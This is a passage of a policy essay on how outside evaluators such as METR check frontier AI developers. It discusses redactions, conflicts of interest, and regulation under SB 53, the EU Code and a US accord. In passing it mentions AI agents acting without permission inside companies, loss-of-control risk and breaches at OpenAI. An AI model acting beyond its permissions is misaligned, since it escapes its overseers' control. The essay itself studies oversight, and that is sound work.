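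Redactions had mattered much less just months earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the danger of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No company had withheld information important to the report's conclusions, except where METR explicitly noted otherwise. The pace of research is a more sensitive subject because rivals could copy whatever works.

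In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that publishing the evidence is often more useful than having an outsider verify a company's claims. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, thinks that most claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. Published evidence would let other developers copy good methods and let independent scientists challenge the conclusions. It would also show which evaluators are competent and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

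The November assessment did badly by this standard. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on the points where other experts might disagree. Anthropic's reason for the redactions still deserves some weight. If the details would help competitors build more capable systems sooner, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company decides which ones to make. A second evaluator with access to the full text could at least check METR's interpretation without publishing anything sensitive.

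| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Boeing's unit | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | The plant | A random draw | Boeing; the FAA approves engineers | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Boeing | METR, from its own funds |
| What the reviewer sees | Emissions on the day | Emissions on the day | Boeing's designs and tests | Internal tools and data |
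| Who controls the findings | The auditor, who wants more work | The auditor, subject to rechecks | Unit members report to the FAA | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact |
| What a bad finding can stop | The regulator can close the plant | The regulator can close the plant | Members can refuse approval | Nothing automatically |

### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw over conflicts of interest if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as the law requires company auditors to be.

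The social ties are a weakness, but METR's reviews don't look like those of a captured reviewer. METR said publicly in May and again in October that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Still, its reviews in March, May, October and November all accepted that the risk was low. The models may have been safe enough, so we can't tell from this record how METR would behave if it thought a model wasn't.

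Money is less of a concern for METR than it was in Gujarat. It evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR receives model access and computing credits from the companies it studies. An evaluator that loses access to the best models can no longer do its most important work, so access can create the same dependence as a fee.

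Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is useful mainly for showing which protections the evaluators lack. National banks in the US pay for their examiners through fees to a federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but a bank can't choose its examiner, withhold the fee after a bad report, or ask the examiner to leave. The regulator can also order the bank to change its practices. Gyges's objection about revocable authority is therefore stronger than the one about friendships, and it would still apply to evaluators with no friends in the industry.

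METR may still have influenced a decision in November. It published its view that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold. Anthropic gave its own reasons and may already have been planning the announcement. If METR's findings hastened it, they did so through persuasion and publicity, which a company can resist when a great deal of money is at stake.

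### What laws and commitments add

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's promises enforceable but lets the developer write them. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must follow the frameworks they publish, report serious incidents, and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also requires a company to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it can comply by saying it used none.

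Penalties for breaking a framework give companies a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that this second document is weaker and contains no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. Dario Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason to keep detailed research plans out of a legal document, but a poor reason to leave out internal use, since the breaches at OpenAI in July happened before any release.

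Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models. They may skip this if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. To use the second exception, they must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. Some exception is necessary because qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company could cause its own search to fail by offering evaluators too little time or access.

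Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires even companies that don't sign to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most advanced models. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and send their reports to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties. It can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw the model. This gives Europe an outside approver with the authority to refuse, though it normally acts after a model is on the market.

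In the United States, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

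The six companies will therefore hire their auditors before anyone has settled the standards. An early start could help, because auditors who have seen the companies' systems may notice gaps in a draft. But a company can also choose an auditor whose usual methods suit it, then argue for standards based on those methods. Cotra's objection also applies, because an auditor can confirm that a company carried out its procedures without learning whether those procedures make its models safer.

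### Cost, speed and the auditor's own business

Companies have reasonable objections to giving outsiders more power. DORA's survey linked outside approval of ordinary software to slower delivery but not to fewer failures. METR's review of automated research took seven weeks, and a delay that long before every release would put a company at a disadvantage when competitors release models every few weeks. Embedded evaluators can shorten the delay by starting while the model is still in training, but they can't eliminate it because the final model may behave differently from earlier versions.

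Doing everything outside the company could also require a much larger staff. The FAA's acting head told the US Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to take back all the work it delegated. This is a strong argument for letting manufacturers run tests and prepare evidence, but a weaker one for letting their employees give final approval to the few design features that could bring down an aircraft.

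For the largest AI developers, the money is a minor problem. The list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces includes $500 billion in deals for computing power at Anthropic alone, and METR's $71 million is about one seven-thousandth of that. Skilled people are much scarcer. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said access is of limited use without relevant expertise and consistent methods. She also said that an evaluator who tests a model without the software around it may miss much of what an agent can do.

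A growing market for audits would bring in more people, but also the conflicts of interest that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in Gujarat. Commercial auditors may also sell other services to the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, and more than half of it was for work other than the audit. Accenture has a similar interest in its relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A harsh report could damage business worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation, though this doesn't mean that its evaluators will be lenient.

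After Enron, Congress barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It also moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors, and created a public body to inspect the auditors' work. Companies still pay their auditors, but the managers whose figures are audited no longer choose them. AI developers could adopt the first two rules immediately. At Anthropic, the Trust could choose reviewers itself instead of approving the company's choice, and require them to have no other business with the company.

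Someone outside the developer needs to recheck the evaluators' work. A government institute could repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests, much as the engineers did in Gujarat, and a levy on developers could pay for both the original tests and the repeats. A second team could repeat the tests even if, as evaluators might object, most of their conclusions are judgements that can't simply be measured again. It could also plant known faults in a model to see whether the first team finds them.

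These changes would make a bad finding more likely to come out, but someone would still have to act on it. Outside reviewers could be given a veto, but they could be wrong, slow or too cautious. A narrower power would avoid much of that problem. If the reviewer found the evidence inadequate, the developer could proceed only after a named body outside management, such as the board's safety committee, had answered the objection in writing. Under that rule, Anthropic's directors would have had to answer METR's May finding, but the finding would still have come three months too late unless the review had started before the release.

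Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Anthropic is an odd choice to draft such a proposal because the result would affect it. A government could still use the proposal as a starting point and give someone other than the developers the power to choose and dismiss evaluators.
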